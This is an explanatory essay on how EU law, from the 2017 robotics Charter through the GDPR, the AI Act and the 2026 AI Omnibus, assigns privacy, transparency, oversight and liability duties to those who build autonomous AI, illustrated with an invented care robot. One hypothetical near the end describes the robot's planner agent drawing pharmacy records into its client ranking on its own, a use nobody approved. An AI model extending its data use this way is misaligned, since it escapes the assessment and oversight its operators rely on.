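# Privacy by design, transparency, fair treatment and due process: what EU policy asks of designers of autonomous AI systems

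## What European proposals asked of designers, 2016 to 2021

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament proposed a code of conduct for people who build robots. The code's privacy clause makes designers responsible for "procedures for valid consent, confidentiality, anonymity, fair treatment and due process". The code is part of a Charter on Robotics annexed to the Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution mainly about who should pay when a robot causes harm.

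Consent means that a person knows what the robot will do with them and their data, and agrees without pressure. Confidentiality means that what the robot learns stays with the people who need it. Anonymity means that nobody can tell whom a record describes. The drafters did not define fair treatment or due process, but Parliament listed non-discrimination and due process in a recital (one of the lettered reasons at the head of a resolution) among the things machine learning makes harder to ensure in decision-making. The ordinary senses therefore fit. Fair treatment rules out discrimination, and due process gives an affected person the chance to learn of a decision, understand it, respond to it and have it reviewed.

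In an invented example, a company sells a city's care service a home-care robot with cameras, microphones and a planner that runs on a language model. The robot reminds clients to take their medicine and calls for help when they fall. Once a week it also ranks the service's 1,000 clients by how urgently each needs a visit from a human carer. It films clients in their bedrooms and records which pills they skip, and a client who drops in the ranking may wait days for a visit without knowing why.

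### Where the wording came from

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, chaired by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg. To inform the group, the committee asked STOA, Parliament's panel for science and technology assessment, to study cyber-physical systems, which are networks of computers, robots and AI that act on the physical world. *How will robots change our lives?* (Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study's three phases. The team first scanned the technology field by field, from aids for disabled people to farming and transport. Engineers and social scientists then developed scenarios up to 2050. In the last phase, "legal backcasting", the team worked back from those scenarios to identify existing laws that might need changing. STOA turned the results into a briefing on seven policy areas and the parliamentary committees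 concerned with them.

According to the study's abstract, which accompanies the chapter by Henshaw and van Barneveld (2016), *CPS for community security and safety*, some effects of these systems are hard to turn into legislation because people dispute whether they are harmful, who should be responsible for them, and whether they are a public matter at all. That may be one reason the ethical duties were put in a code, while a directive was requested for liability.

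The draft that Delvaux put before the committee on 31 May, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), already contained the complete privacy clause, and nobody changed its wording before the vote. The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* (2010) makes psychologists responsible for procedures covering the same five things, in the same order and the same words. The passages on keeping people unidentifiable and on destroying data at a person's request also match, as does most of what the Charter says about research ethics committees. The Charter's "licence for designers", a list of thirteen instructions, is similarly close to a 2014 conference paper by Riek and Howard, *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, down to the phrase about obvious opt-out mechanisms with "kill switches" in brackets. Parliament thanked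 STOA's foresight unit for help with the Charter but cited neither text, so the borrowing is an inference, though the similarities make any other conclusion hard to reach.

If the drafters did work from these texts, they made them stricter, mostly by leaving out qualifications. Riek and Howard wanted "maximal, reasonable transparency"; the licence has "maximal transparency". They called predictable behaviour desirable, while under the licence designers should ensure it. They also wanted designers to make informed consent as easy as reasonable design objectives allow. They explained that customers who can get a service only through a robot are not in a position to give such consent. Under the Charter, designers should obtain consent before any interaction between human and machine. The British Psychological Society lets researchers set time limits on withdrawing data, such as when answers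 are pooled, provided they tell participants. Under the Charter, designers should comply with any deletion request, with no time limit, which would be difficult once a client's recordings have been used to train a model.

Much of the trouble with the clause comes from this move out of the laboratory. A psychologist studying memory rarely needs to know which participant gave which answer, but a care robot has to identify people to avoid reminding someone to take the wrong pill. The Charter allows identification only in "exceptional circumstances" and with clear consent, whereas home care would require it every day. Requiring consent before any interaction is also unworkable when a neighbour walks in, or when the client is unconscious and the robot has to act.

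The Charter also keeps the psychologists' list of procedures for "due process" but drops their code's requirement that the procedures be consistent with participants' rights. Those rights include natural justice, the old common-law idea that nobody should lose out without a fair hearing.

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee commissioned from a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, found a more practical gap. A family will often provide the robot for an elderly relative, but the consent that counts is the relative's. Nevejans also wanted consent to be more than a formality at the time of purchase, and wanted users to be able to stop the robot from collecting personal data at any time. For the care robot, this means asking for the client's consent in words the client can follow, and asking again when the robot gains a new function.

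### The duties in the Charter

The table lists the main duties. Reversibility comes from the code for engineers, and the other duties come from the licence for designers. The right-hand column applies each duty to the invented robot.

| Duty | What the Charter asks of designers | In the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy by design | Build in features that keep private information secure and limit it to appropriate uses | Images stay on the device unless someone has fallen |
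| Kill switch | Provide an obvious way to opt out, so far as reasonable design objectives allow | One button stops movement and recording; the designer must decide whether the fall alarm stops too |
| Reversibility | Give the robot a model of which actions it can undo, and how | It can cancel a reminder, but it cannot take back a swallowed pill |
| Traceable decision steps | Make it possible to reconstruct decisions, with tracing tools from the design stage on | The care service can find out why a client dropped from 40th place to 400th |
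| Maximal transparency | Program the system as openly as possible | The city can inspect the rules and data behind the ranking |
| Predictability | Ensure predictable behaviour, and analyse how people and robot may misread each other or fail | Engineers test what follows when a client answers a reminder with a joke |
| Identification as a robot | Make sure people can tell that they are dealing with a robot | The voice that rings the emergency line announces that it is a machine |
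| Ethics review before tests | Get a research ethics committee's approval before involving people or testing in a real environment | No trial in a client's flat without it |

In the body of the resolution, the European Parliament added several principles missing from Delvaux's draft. Under paragraph 3, humans should have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and special attention should go to the attachments that children, old people and disabled people may form to robots. Under paragraph 12, on transparency, it should always be possible to give the reasons for a decision made with AI that can substantially affect someone's life. It must also always be possible to reduce the system's computations to a form that humans can understand. Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic that contributed to the decision.

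This is hard to reconcile with the licence, under which designers should build tools that help to explain a robot's behaviour, "even if limited", at levels suited to experts, operators and users. The difference is large for the care robot. A log can record that the planner moved a client down the list after three weeks without a missed pill. Turning the language model's calculations into something a carer can read is a very different task, and Parliament did not explain how to do it.

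In paragraph 14, Parliament wanted special attention given to robots that threaten confidentiality because they are placed in traditionally private spaces and can extract and send personal and sensitive data. This description fits the care robot almost exactly.

In paragraph 20, Parliament moved from ethics to existing law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding and unrelated to the Charter on Robotics, protects private life and personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Video frames showing the client, a recorded voice, a list of missed pills and a place in the weekly ranking are all personal data.

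The GDPR was on the statute book when Parliament voted and began to apply in May 2018. Parliament asked the Commission, the EU's executive, to clarify how it covers cameras and sensors in robots, and to see that robot makers follow its principles:

- privacy by design and by default, so that protection is part of the product and is switched on when the client unpacks it;
- data minimisation, which means collecting no more than the purpose needs;
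- purpose limitation, which would stop the company from reusing fall-detection video to, say, train a sales assistant;
- controls and remedies for the people whose data the robot handles.

Delvaux's draft did not mention the GDPR. The committee's version of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, added a recital on it. The report also says that privacy problems might remain where appliances exchange data with each other and with databases "without human intervention", a concern that stayed in the final text.

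In paragraph 21, the European Parliament stressed that designers are responsible for products that are safe, secure and fit for purpose. It called for "security by design" and for the protection of whole networks of connected robots, since an intruder who gets into one may reach the others. In the same paragraph it called the free movement of data paramount to the digital economy. A designer deciding how much data the care robot should send to the company's servers could therefore find support in the paragraph for sending either more or less.

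### Autonomy, and who answers for it

Parliament defined a robot's autonomy in recital AA as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world "independently of external control or influence". It called this autonomy purely technological and said its degree depends on how sophisticated the robot's interaction with its surroundings was designed to be. Nevejans found the definition coherent except for the words "or influence". A robot decides on the basis of what its sensors pick up, which is an outside influence, so those words would exclude every robot. Without them, the definition works. The care robot has little autonomy when it reads out a reminder at eight o'clock and more when it decides by itself whether to call an ambulance after a silence.

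The code for engineers also uses "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to make an informed and uncoerced decision about dealing with robots, which is more clearly called personal autonomy. Robot autonomy and personal autonomy can conflict, since a robot that decides more for its client may leave the client less to decide.

The duties in the licence do not increase with a robot's autonomy. A designer owes the same predictability and traceability for a vacuum cleaner as for a machine that plans its own day. The European Parliament asked designers to ensure predictability even though it acknowledged, in recital AI, that robots able to learn bring "a certain degree of unpredictability" and may deal with their surroundings in unforeseeable ways.

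Parliament proposed that responsibility for harm should vary with a robot's autonomy, but it reversed its own draft on how. Under paragraph 28 of Delvaux's draft, liability would depend on the instructions given to the robot and on its autonomy, so that the more it could learn or act by itself, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". Paragraph 56 of the adopted resolution starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that the greater the robot's learning capability or autonomy, and the longer its training, "the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be".

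Suppose that over six months the care robot has learned that one client's long silences are naps, and one afternoon it mistakes a stroke for a nap. Under the draft rule, the company and the care service could each argue that the error came from the robot's own learning and that their share of the responsibility should shrink accordingly. The draft raised the possibility that the robot itself could bear the rest. One recital called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible, and one option for the Commission to study was giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", with their own rights and obligations. Without such a person, or a fund standing behind it, the client would bear the loss. The rule would also have rewarded a company for making its robots more autonomous, since every step away from human control would have reduced what it owed.

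Under the adopted text, a robot's learning and autonomy increase the responsibility of the human who trained it. Parliament added that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Delvaux had treated autonomy as a reason to reduce people's responsibility, but had already wanted a longer "education" to increase the responsibility of the robot's "teacher". Electronic personality stayed on the list of options to study, now "in the long run".

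Nevejans finished her study in October 2016, between the draft and the vote, and argued strongly against electronic persons. She reasoned that a company can be a legal person because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the robot, the new status adds nothing, and if nobody does, the law is treating a machine without will or feeling as a person who can owe a duty. She wanted only physical persons to be liable, with insurance to pay the victim. The resolution does not mention her study, so it is impossible to tell from the text whether the study influenced Parliament.

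Paragraph 56 does not define the trainer. In the stroke case, this could be the company that trained the planner, the care workers who corrected the robot day by day, or even the client, whose naps the robot learned from. Parliament also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills that a robot has taught itself, yet it made the trainer answer for "learning capability", which covers both. Nevejans had feared that, under the earlier version, judges with little knowledge of the technology would struggle with such distinctions. She proposed a simpler scheme, in which the designer or producer would be liable for faults in design and production, the user or owner for harm done in use or while the robot is still learning, and the programmer of an added application for harm that the application causes. If several shops had hired the same self-learning robot and nobody could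 establish which of them taught it what, the firm that hired it out would stay liable. Her scheme is better than Parliament's for a designer who wants to know in advance what he or she will be liable for.

### A voluntary code and a request

None of these proposals was legally binding. Binding EU law consists mainly of regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the GDPR, applies directly in every member state, while a directive requires the states to pass national laws that achieve its goals. Courts and authorities can enforce both. A parliamentary resolution only states what Parliament thinks and wants. The right to introduce legislation generally belongs to the Commission, but Parliament can ask it for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons.

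The European Parliament used that power to ask for a directive on civil law rules, mainly about liability. It asked only that the Commission "take into account" the Charter's principles when proposing legal acts on robotics. The code for engineers is voluntary, according to its preamble. Even if the Commission had granted everything Parliament asked for, the licence for designers would not have become law.

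Nevejans pointed out that "charter" and "code of good conduct" are not legal terms, and that a document with such a name has only the force that something else gives it. Codes of this kind normally come from a profession that regulates itself and can expel members who break the rules. This one came from a parliament, and roboticists had no professional body that could expel them. A code also cannot bind outsiders, such as the people who buy robots. She found the licence for designers even weaker. A licence is ordinarily a contract in which the owner of a right, such as a right in software, sets the terms on which another person may use it. The designers' licence grants nothing, and it has two parties only if someone writes it into a contract. Until then, its force is "merely" moral. Putting different kinds of codes and licences under one heading made it even harder to tell how much weight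 each should carry.

Her objection implies a remedy for the invented city. If the care service copies the licence into its purchase contract, the company owes the service traceable decisions and a kill switch, just as it owes a working battery. The clients gain less because they are not parties to the contract.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, defended the code in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017). He regretted that the press had written mostly about personhood for robots, which he called "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", and thought the code was the most important of the recommendations. Engineering and computing degrees rarely include ethics, so a code that prompts engineers to think about their responsibilities is useful even without sanctions. He welcomed the call for a risk assessment with every funding proposal, noting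 that BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical risks of robots, already showed how to do one. He welcomed the tracing tools most, because regulators can do little about algorithms they cannot inspect.

This defends the code's contents but does not answer the point about legal force, which Winfield did not really dispute. His comparison was with airliners, which people trust because of tough certification and thorough accident investigation, and he saw an urgent need for standards, a European agency and safety certification for care robots. On that reading, the code was a start, and its strongest supporters were already asking for enforceable rules.

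The Commission did not propose the directive. It promised ethics guidelines in an April 2018 communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and appointed a group of outside experts to write them.

### From the Charter to a draft law

In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, published a statement on AI, robotics and "autonomous" systems. The group put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it held that only human beings have autonomy in the ethical sense. The statement set out nine principles, including human dignity, data protection, accountability and the rule of law, which covered access to justice and redress. It also raised two possible new rights, one to meaningful human contact and one not to be profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged. The first might matter more to someone cared for by a robot than anything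 in the 2017 Charter. The statement offered less to engineers because it had nothing like the licence, with its kill switches and tracing tools. The group called instead for a common international framework of ethics and law.

In April 2019, the Commission's expert group returned to engineering requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and a long checklist that includes a question about a stop button. Traceability is part of the transparency requirement, and people should know when they are dealing with an AI system.

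The experts went beyond the Charter in two ways. They said fairness has a procedural side, which is the ability to contest decisions by AI systems and the humans who operate them, and to seek effective redress. This comes close to defining the due process that Parliament had left undefined. They also tied the designer's work to the system's autonomy, saying that, other things being equal, the less oversight humans can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Like the code, the guidelines were voluntary.

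On 20 October 2020 Parliament made another request for legislation under Article 225, this time attaching the complete text of a draft regulation. For high-risk technologies, the draft required full human oversight, including the means to regain control by altering or halting the system, and safeguards against bias and discrimination. It gave people a right to seek redress for harm. National authorities would oversee these requirements, and companies could apply for a European certificate of ethical compliance. In a separate resolution on the same day, Parliament proposed strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for operators of high-risk systems. This shifted the focus of responsibility from the trainer in paragraph 56 to the operator, as the person who controls the risk. Parliament also dropped the idea of electronic persons, since it saw no need to give AI legal personality.

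The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It turned much of the earlier licence into binding requirements for high-risk systems, backed by fines. Tracing tools became automatic logs and technical documentation. The kill switch became part of human oversight, along with the ability to override or reverse the system's output. Predictability became accuracy and robustness, which engineers can measure. Most of the obligations fell on providers, broadly the companies that put a system on the market, and some fell on its professional users. For systems outside the high-risk group, the Commission kept voluntary codes of conduct, alongside a few disclosure duties.

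Of the privacy clause's five procedures, the Commission left consent, confidentiality and anonymity largely to the GDPR. Instead of consent before every interaction, its proposal required only that people be told they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The proposal kept fair treatment mainly as a duty to examine training data for bias. It dropped almost all of due process, including the right to redress that Parliament had proposed. A client at the bottom of the care robot's ranking would have had no right under the proposal to complain or ask for reasons. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called the absence of the affected individual from the proposal a blind spot.

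## Which rules bind a designer, and from when

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, and the GDPR both assign duties according to the role a party plays, such as deciding why personal data are used or selling a system under its own name. Neither law contains duties for "designers". The duties fall on the employer, not on its engineers, and one company can hold several roles at once. Anyone designing an autonomous system therefore has to find out which roles their employer holds before looking up a particular rule.

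### Four questions for finding the role

Which rules bind a designer, and from when, depends more on facts than on labels. A company that decides what happens to the data is not a processor, even if a contract calls it one.

1. Who decides why and how to process personal data? Under the GDPR, that party is the controller. Anyone who processes the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. Two parties that take the decisions together are joint controllers and have to agree on who does what.
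2. Who markets the system under their own name? Under the AI Act, that party is the provider, even if it paid another firm to do the building. If the system is part of a physical product, product law has a parallel role, the manufacturer, for whoever makes the product or has it made and sells it under their own name.
3. Who supplies the model? Most large language models are "general-purpose" models under the AI Act, meaning that they can do many kinds of task and that other firms build them into products. Whoever markets such a model is its provider, with a separate set of duties that concern the model alone.
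4. Who uses the system at work? That party is the deployer.

In the invented example, four parties are involved in providing the care robot. The company builds the robot, a model supplier licenses the language model for its planner, a cloud host stores the recordings, and the city's care service puts the robots in clients' homes.

| Party | GDPR | AI Act | Product law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Processor while it handles clients' data for the city; controller for any data it uses for its own ends | Provider of the robot's AI system | Manufacturer |
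| Model supplier | Processor if clients' data reach its servers; otherwise no role | Provider of a general-purpose model | Supplier of a component |
| Cloud host | Processor | As a rule, none | As a rule, none |
| City | Controller | Deployer | None |

The company's role under the GDPR is the easiest to get wrong. It is a processor while it stores recordings so that the city can review a fall. If it keeps the same recordings to improve its planner, it becomes the controller for that use, because the purpose is its own, and it has a controller's duties towards clients it may never have met. The model supplier would also become a controller if it kept the planner's requests to train its next model. If an engineer runs the model on the robot itself, so that nothing reaches the supplier, the supplier falls outside the GDPR.

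Many of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so it matters whether the care robot is one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. A ranking that decides who waits for a visit probably belongs on that list, although the company could argue that it only sets an order among people who are all eligible. The Act exempts some listed systems that do minor preparatory work, but never those that profile people by automatically evaluating things like their health or behaviour. The care robot's ranking profiles people in this way, so the exemption does not cover it.

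### How a role changes hands

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a party that did not build a high-risk system can become its provider in three ways, and the city could do so unintentionally through any of them.

If the city's care service markets the robot to residents under its own name, as "City Companion", the city becomes the provider, although a contract can divide the work differently between the city and the company.

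The city could also modify the robot substantially. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Replacing a worn battery does not qualify, but retraining the ranking on hospital records very likely would.

Lastly, the city could give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the care service had not bought a ranking system and instead asked a general AI office assistant to sort its clients by urgency. The assistant's maker never intended that use, so the city would become the provider of a high-risk system.

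The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate and give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. Whether or not the original provider has to help, the city would have to supply technical documentation for software that others wrote and show that the system meets the requirements. A care service that wants to remain a deployer should leave the company's name on the robot and ask the company to make any changes.

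Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company can fine-tune its planner on a few thousand care conversations and stay far below that threshold.

A party's duties can also change under the other laws, depending on what it does. A processor that starts deciding the purposes of data processing becomes a controller. Someone who substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, its security law for products with digital elements.

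### Why the GDPR misses the people who build things

Article 25 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to Article 25 of the AI Act, requires data protection by design and by default, but it binds only controllers. For the care robot, the controller is the city, which did not decide where the cameras point or what the robot stores by default. Producers appear only in recital 78, under which they "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when developing products. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

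The gap is widest when a family buys the robot for an elderly relative, the case that worried Nevejans. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the family is probably exempt. If all the data stay on the robot, the company processes none of them. Article 25 then binds nobody, although the robot films the bedroom in the same way.

In 2009, the EU's data protection authorities asked for a duty that would bind designers and producers of technology as well as controllers. In January 2013, Jan Philipp Albrecht, the member in charge of the GDPR in Parliament's civil liberties committee, put such a duty into his draft report. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling, described how it would have worked. A "producer" was anyone who creates systems that controllers or processors are meant to use to process personal data. Producers would have had to build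 in principles such as data minimisation and purpose limitation, and ensure that their products let controllers comply by default. The draft seemed to allow the highest level of fines against producers, but not compensation claims from individuals.

The negotiators dropped the duty. Parliament also wanted to bind processors, but the final text of Article 25 left them out too. Lawmakers instead expected that controllers, who had to comply, would look for products that let them do so, and that producers would meet that demand.

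The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions and advises on legislation, called the restriction to controllers "a serious limitation" on 31 May 2018, six days after the GDPR began to apply. PANELFIT's *The scope of DPbDD*, part of the guidelines of an EU-funded research project, quotes this criticism and explains how controllers' demand for data protection is supposed to reach developers. A controller that commissions software can write data protection into the specification and check it before accepting the work. A controller that buys a finished product can only compare the available products with a list of requirements, and usually cannot inspect how they work. It is still fully responsible, and according to PANELFIT, it cannot excuse an inadequate product by saying that adequate ones were too expensive or did not exist.

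Strictly applied, that means the city has to do without a robot if none on the market has acceptable settings. A large city may persuade a manufacturer to change them, for instance through a public tender, which recital 78 mentions, but a nurse who runs a small home-care business has no such influence. Supervisory authorities pursue the party they can reach. In 2020 the Italian authority fined the phone company Wind Tre partly because it had lost control of subcontractors who ran marketing campaigns for it.

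Product law fills part of the gap. Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio equipment, including any robot with Wi-Fi, have had to build in safeguards for users' personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act will add a duty to limit the data a product processes. Both requirements apply to the family's robot and the city's, but they cover only a fraction of what Article 25 requires of a controller.

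### The German proposal to bind manufacturers

The 2013 idea returned in 2025, mostly from Germany. In July EFDPO (2025), the European federation of data protection officers, proposed requiring manufacturers to offer only products that customers can use in compliance with the GDPR, and to prove it. On 4 December the German federal government and the heads of the state governments agreed on a modernisation agenda. One of its aims, Inside Privacy reported, was to shift some responsibility from users to the makers of standard IT products.

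Eight days later Germany's data protection authorities, who meet as the DSK, backed the plan in a resolution. The DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025) argues that Article 25 is in substance addressed to manufacturers, importers and suppliers but binds only their customers. Binding manufacturers would shift responsibility to those who make the basic design decisions. Customers with no influence on a product would no longer bear the legal risk alone, and they could rely on a declaration of conformity from the manufacturer. The authorities had made much the same proposal in 2019.

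The DSK set out a fuller version on 10 March 2026 in its *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (2026), asking for all the GDPR's data protection principles to apply to manufacturers and suppliers. Manufacturers would also provide standard information for the paperwork that controllers must complete, including the impact assessment for risky processing, so that controllers would only have to adapt it to their own situation. Processors would become responsible for privacy-friendly default settings. On 27 March the Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's state governments, asked the Commission to propose manufacturer responsibility along the lines of the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act.

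The care robot illustrates the case for binding designers as well as controllers. The company decides once whether images leave the device, and that decision affects every client of every city that buys the robot. If the rules bind only controllers, each city has to find the same flaw and negotiate the same fix.

Inside Privacy stated the main objection in 2013. A producer may process no personal data, and it was unclear how data protection authorities would supervise such a company. Producers also cannot foresee everything customers will do. The maker of a camera module does not know whether the module will end up in a care robot or above a shop door, so it cannot judge how long anyone needs to keep the pictures.

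The Bundesrat's wording largely deals with the problem of foresight. The Bundesrat wants manufacturers to guarantee that customers can lawfully carry out at least the processing a product performs as standard. The company would then be responsible for the settings it ships and the uses it advertises, and the city would be responsible for anything it changes. Supervision is the harder problem, because someone would have to inspect products before any complaint about data had arisen.

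The DSK's reassurance on cost is less convincing. In December it said that manufacturers would face no considerable extra duties because the Cyber Resilience Act already imposes most of them. Three months later it said the Act's duties covered security and data minimisation, and asked for all the other data protection principles as well, such as purpose limitation and limits on storage. That would add considerably to manufacturers' duties. The change may well be worthwhile, because a manufacturer could do once what hundreds of cities now have to do separately, but manufacturers would be right to expect higher costs.

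The change could most obviously be made through the Data Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's draft contained no proposal on manufacturers, so the Bundesrat had to ask for one. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. An earlier draft of that position, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the main points of the October agreement are that the definition of personal data stays as it is and that there will be new rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), AI training and cookies. A duty for manufacturers is not among these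 points, so the Council appears not to have taken up the German request. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but the objections Rudl reports concern cookies.

Parliament has not yet adopted a text. In early October Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its political camps still far apart, and Rudl expected a position in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, by the German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, includes draft amendments that members could take up to make manufacturers accountable for data protection by design. Until such a rule becomes law, a company that only builds the robot has no design duty under the GDPR, except to the extent that its customers' contracts impose one.

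### Does more autonomy mean more duties?

Unlike the 2017 licence for designers, the AI Act distinguishes between systems, mainly by their purpose and how much harm they could do. A simple statistical model that ranks care clients is high-risk, while an AI agent that books meeting rooms for the same care service is not, even if it works for hours on its own and chooses its own tools. Letting the care robot call an ambulance directly, instead of alerting a carer first as before, does not by itself move the robot into a higher class.

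Autonomy does appear in the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The Commission set the bar low in guidelines of February 2025, excluding only systems that work entirely through manual human involvement. Almost anything with a trained model inside passes. Above the bar, autonomy matters in a few specific places:

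- Human oversight of a high-risk system has to be in proportion to its risks, its level of autonomy and its context (Article 14).
- When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it has to weigh how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it (Article 7).
- If a high-risk system goes on learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications (Article 43). Unplanned ones may.
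- Autonomy and access to tools are among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its supplier (Annex XIII).

The rule on oversight is the most important of these for the care robot. Once the robot can call an ambulance without asking, the company has to think harder about how a carer would notice a wrong call and cancel it. In 2019 the Commission's expert group also wanted stricter testing and governance in such cases. Human involvement matters more directly under the GDPR, because people have special rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them.

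The Machinery Regulation ties duties to autonomy most closely, with specific requirements for machines with evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. If a machine relies on self-evolving behaviour, learned from data, to keep people safe, an independent body must assess it before it is sold. These duties fall on the manufacturer, so under this regulation the company that designs the robot is directly responsible for its autonomy.

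The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. Two law firms' summaries of the AI Omnibus, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and Cooley's, do not list such a category among the changes. An agent is an AI system like any other, and the duties that apply depend on how it is used. An agent cannot be a provider or a deployer, because the Act reserves those roles for people, companies and public bodies.

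The Commission has dealt with agents partly through the models that drive them. In August 2025 it approved a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts. Under the code's safety chapter, suppliers of models with systemic risk should consider capabilities such as operating autonomously, planning far ahead and using tools. The chapter affects the care robot only through its model supplier, and only if the model is one of the most powerful.

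The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, but an agent may find a use that nobody intended. Suppose the company gives the planner access to pharmacy records so that it can order refills. The planner detects that late refills predict falls and begins to use them in the ranking. No person has modified the robot or changed its purpose, yet the ranking now depends on data that the company's assessment never covered. Article 25 fits this case badly because it assumes that a person makes the change. A regulator would probably turn to the company, because it connected the planner to the records. The company can reduce the uncertainty by restricting each tool to a stated task and recording in the technical documentation which changes the planner may make by itself.

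### Why the high-risk rules start late

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months, to December 2027, for the listed uses, such as the care robot's ranking. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it postponed them by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The postponement also covers Article 25.

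The second recital of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the official reasons. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the bodies that assess systems, and this made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. As Cuatrecasas recounts, Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are not ready. In the final vote, members of Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to prevent legal uncertainty, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

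Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Omnibus does too little for companies because the AI Act still regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", since the EU has mainly bought itself time. If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

On the other side, trade unions, consumer organisations and civil-society groups attacked the Commission's deregulation programme. Rudl reports that they called it the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights. They were criticising the package more than these particular dates, but their concern also makes sense for the delay. A client at the bottom of the care robot's list has to wait until December 2027 for the Act's rules on data quality, logging and human oversight, although the robot may already be in use. The GDPR still protects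 that client in the meantime.

The reasons for the delay are good where duties depend on standards, since a small company can hardly prove compliance when nobody has settled how to measure it. They are weaker for duties that need no standard, such as the city's duty to tell its staff how to overrule a ranking.

The AI Omnibus also eased the duty to train staff in using AI, widened the permission to use sensitive data for bias testing, and banned systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

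It changed two more things for the care robot. The first is which law covers the robot as a machine. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk requirements applied directly to machinery. The lawmakers have now moved those requirements into machinery law, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, notes that the transfer includes the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Machinery law will therefore cover the robot's moving body, while the AI Act will still cover its ranking as a listed use. If the company marketed the robot for monitoring an illness, medical device law could apply as well, and the lawmakers did not make the same change for medical devices.

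The second change narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine whether AI inside a product is high-risk. The component's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that serve only convenience or user assistance do not count. The fall alarm has a safety purpose, unlike the part of the planner that chats with clients about the weather.

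If the company lawfully sold at least one robot of a given model before the start date, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption gives the company a reason to leave its design alone, which will be hard with a planner that needs regular updates. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Cooley lists that date as a new deadline, but it was already in the 2024 Act.

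The table gives the dates as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Date | What applies | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | GDPR | Controllers and processors |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: first bans on harmful practices; staff training in AI, eased in July 2026 | Providers and deployers |
| 1 August 2025 | Security and privacy requirements for connected radio equipment | Manufacturers |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for general-purpose models; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Model providers |
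| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine | Providers and deployers |
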